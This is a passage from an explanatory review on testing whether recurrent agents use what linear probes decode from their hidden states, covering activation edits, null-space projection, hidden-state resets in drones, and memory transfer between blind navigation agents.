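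Even 53.2% probably understates how much the agent uses these channels. They affect its action only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude moments when it was pushing one. Edits at those moments should fail, however much the agent relies on the channels at other times.

A probe edit can fail for other reasons. In 2024 the researchers found that weak edits sometimes didn't produce the intended action, while strong ones could make the agent act at random. They also edited activations only at the square where the box or agent currently stood, so activations at other squares still represented the old plan.

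More generally, the direction that best predicts something may not be the one the network uses. Suppose a network holds the lamp's colour in two units that always have the same value, but only the first affects the action. A probe that relies on the second unit will predict the colour perfectly, but editing that unit will not change the action, even though the agent uses the colour at every junction.

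Allchin edited decoded directions in agents that played poorly even though their hidden task state was easy to read. In one task, the agent had to make a string end in 101. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the edits produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction. Only three of the five agents were more sensitive to the decoded direction than to a random one.

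For comparison, Allchin tested seven agents whose training had included a task that made them represent the state. In these agents, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random directions. So an agent that plays poorly despite a high probe score may still use the information, but badly or in only some of the situations where it should.

### Removing the information

Another way to test for use is to delete the information and see whether the agent does worse. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest deletion is

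z ← z − (z·w) w

This removes the component of the activations z along w, so the probe's output no longer varies with the state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, applied the method to a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Like the DRC, the network carries partial results forward while the whole puzzle stays in view, though it isn't a reinforcement learning agent. Probes on its final state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, and with more than 90% accuracy whether a path joined the start of a maze to the goal.

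Deleting the probes' directions made little difference, no more than deleting random ones. But the network did depend on its recurrent state, because the share of valid maze paths fell by 32.5 percentage points when Rodrigues and Kang removed one of its two recurrent states at every step. Either the network didn't use the decoded information, or it also held that information along other directions. The second could happen as in the two-unit example, where deleting one copy of the colour leaves the other intact.

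A more thorough version, iterative null-space projection, trains a new probe after each deletion and removes that probe's direction too, until no linear probe succeeds. This removes linear copies of the information, but each deletion also removes anything else encoded along the same direction, and each additional deletion may move the activations further from those that occurred in training. Comparing the damage with that from an equal number of random deletions helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of shifting the activations, but random directions may carry less useful information of any kind.

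In the binary example, the hidden state has only one direction, so removing the probe's direction for the previous input sets the whole state to 0. The agent stops acting, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had relied on the previous input. A narrower edit, changing the state from 1.625 to 1.125, avoids this mistake. It changes the encoded previous input from 1 to 0 without affecting the latest one, and the agent still acts.

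Clearing the entire hidden state is the bluntest form of removal. In Conrad and colleagues' study, a safety system or a person sometimes takes control of the drone and then hands it back. In the meantime, the network keeps updating its hidden state on observations produced by the other controller's steering. Resetting the state at the handover led to more collisions because it discarded useful memory along with any confusion.

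The researchers also copied the hidden state from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. Collisions after the swap increased by 4.6%. The drone's behaviour therefore depends on its hidden state, although swapping the whole state can't show which of its contents made the difference. Conrad and colleagues also found that past facts became harder to decode after an interruption, but they warn that the information may still be there in another form.

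### Handing the memory to another agent

Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents are much stronger evidence of memory than a probe alone. Each agent is an LSTM that has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. It receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, but it can't see or feel the walls. It can only infer a collision when a move takes it less far than it should. A linear probe on the hidden state identified these collisions with 98% accuracy. A single position doesn't reveal a collision, so the network must have combined information from more than one step.

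The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their average efficiency was 62.9%, where a successful episode scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed episode scores 0. Much of the extra distance came from following walls and taking routes that did not lead to the goal.

After an agent reached the goal, the researchers placed a second agent at the original starting point and gave it the first agent's final hidden state. They had separately trained this second agent, which had the same design, to use such states. It reached the goal with 85.0% efficiency, often skipping the first agent's detours. It did about equally well travelling from the goal back to the start, so it wasn't just replaying a list of moves. None of the test houses had appeared in training, so the information about their layout had to come from the first agent's journey.

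The second agent's 22-point improvement over the first overstates how much the hidden state helped. A second agent that started with an empty state scored about 72%, 13 points lower than one given the real state, so the remaining 9 points or so must have had another cause. In another control, an agent with random weights followed the trained agent's path, and the second agent received the resulting hidden state. This helped no more than an empty state. An untrained network may retain traces of its path, as echo state networks do, but here another agent couldn't learn to use them to navigate.

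This experiment shows that the hidden state contains information about the house in a form that an agent can use to choose its actions. It doesn't quite show that the first agent used that information, because the second agent was trained separately and could have learned to use something that the first did not. The second agent is therefore still a kind of probe, though it has to navigate successfully instead of matching a label.

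The researchers also gave the first agent a window test like the one Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used. With a window of one observation, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving up to a window of about 1,000 observations, during which it travelled 89 metres on average. Short windows could have hurt performance partly by producing hidden states unfamiliar to the agent. But agents trained with a window of 256 observations, the longest the researchers could manage, still did worse than those with no limit.

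The limits on memory show that the agent's success depends on old observations, and the transfer shows that its hidden state contains a usable record of the house. The agent may still rely on only some parts of that record.

The record is also selective. When the researchers trained decoders to recover where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, the errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves than for the rest of the route. If the record were a simple fading trace, the errors would depend on how long ago the agent had been somewhere, not on whether the trip was useful.

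Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from agents with a depth camera, although such agents can take more efficient routes than agents without one. An agent that sees the walls as it approaches them has less need to keep a map in memory.
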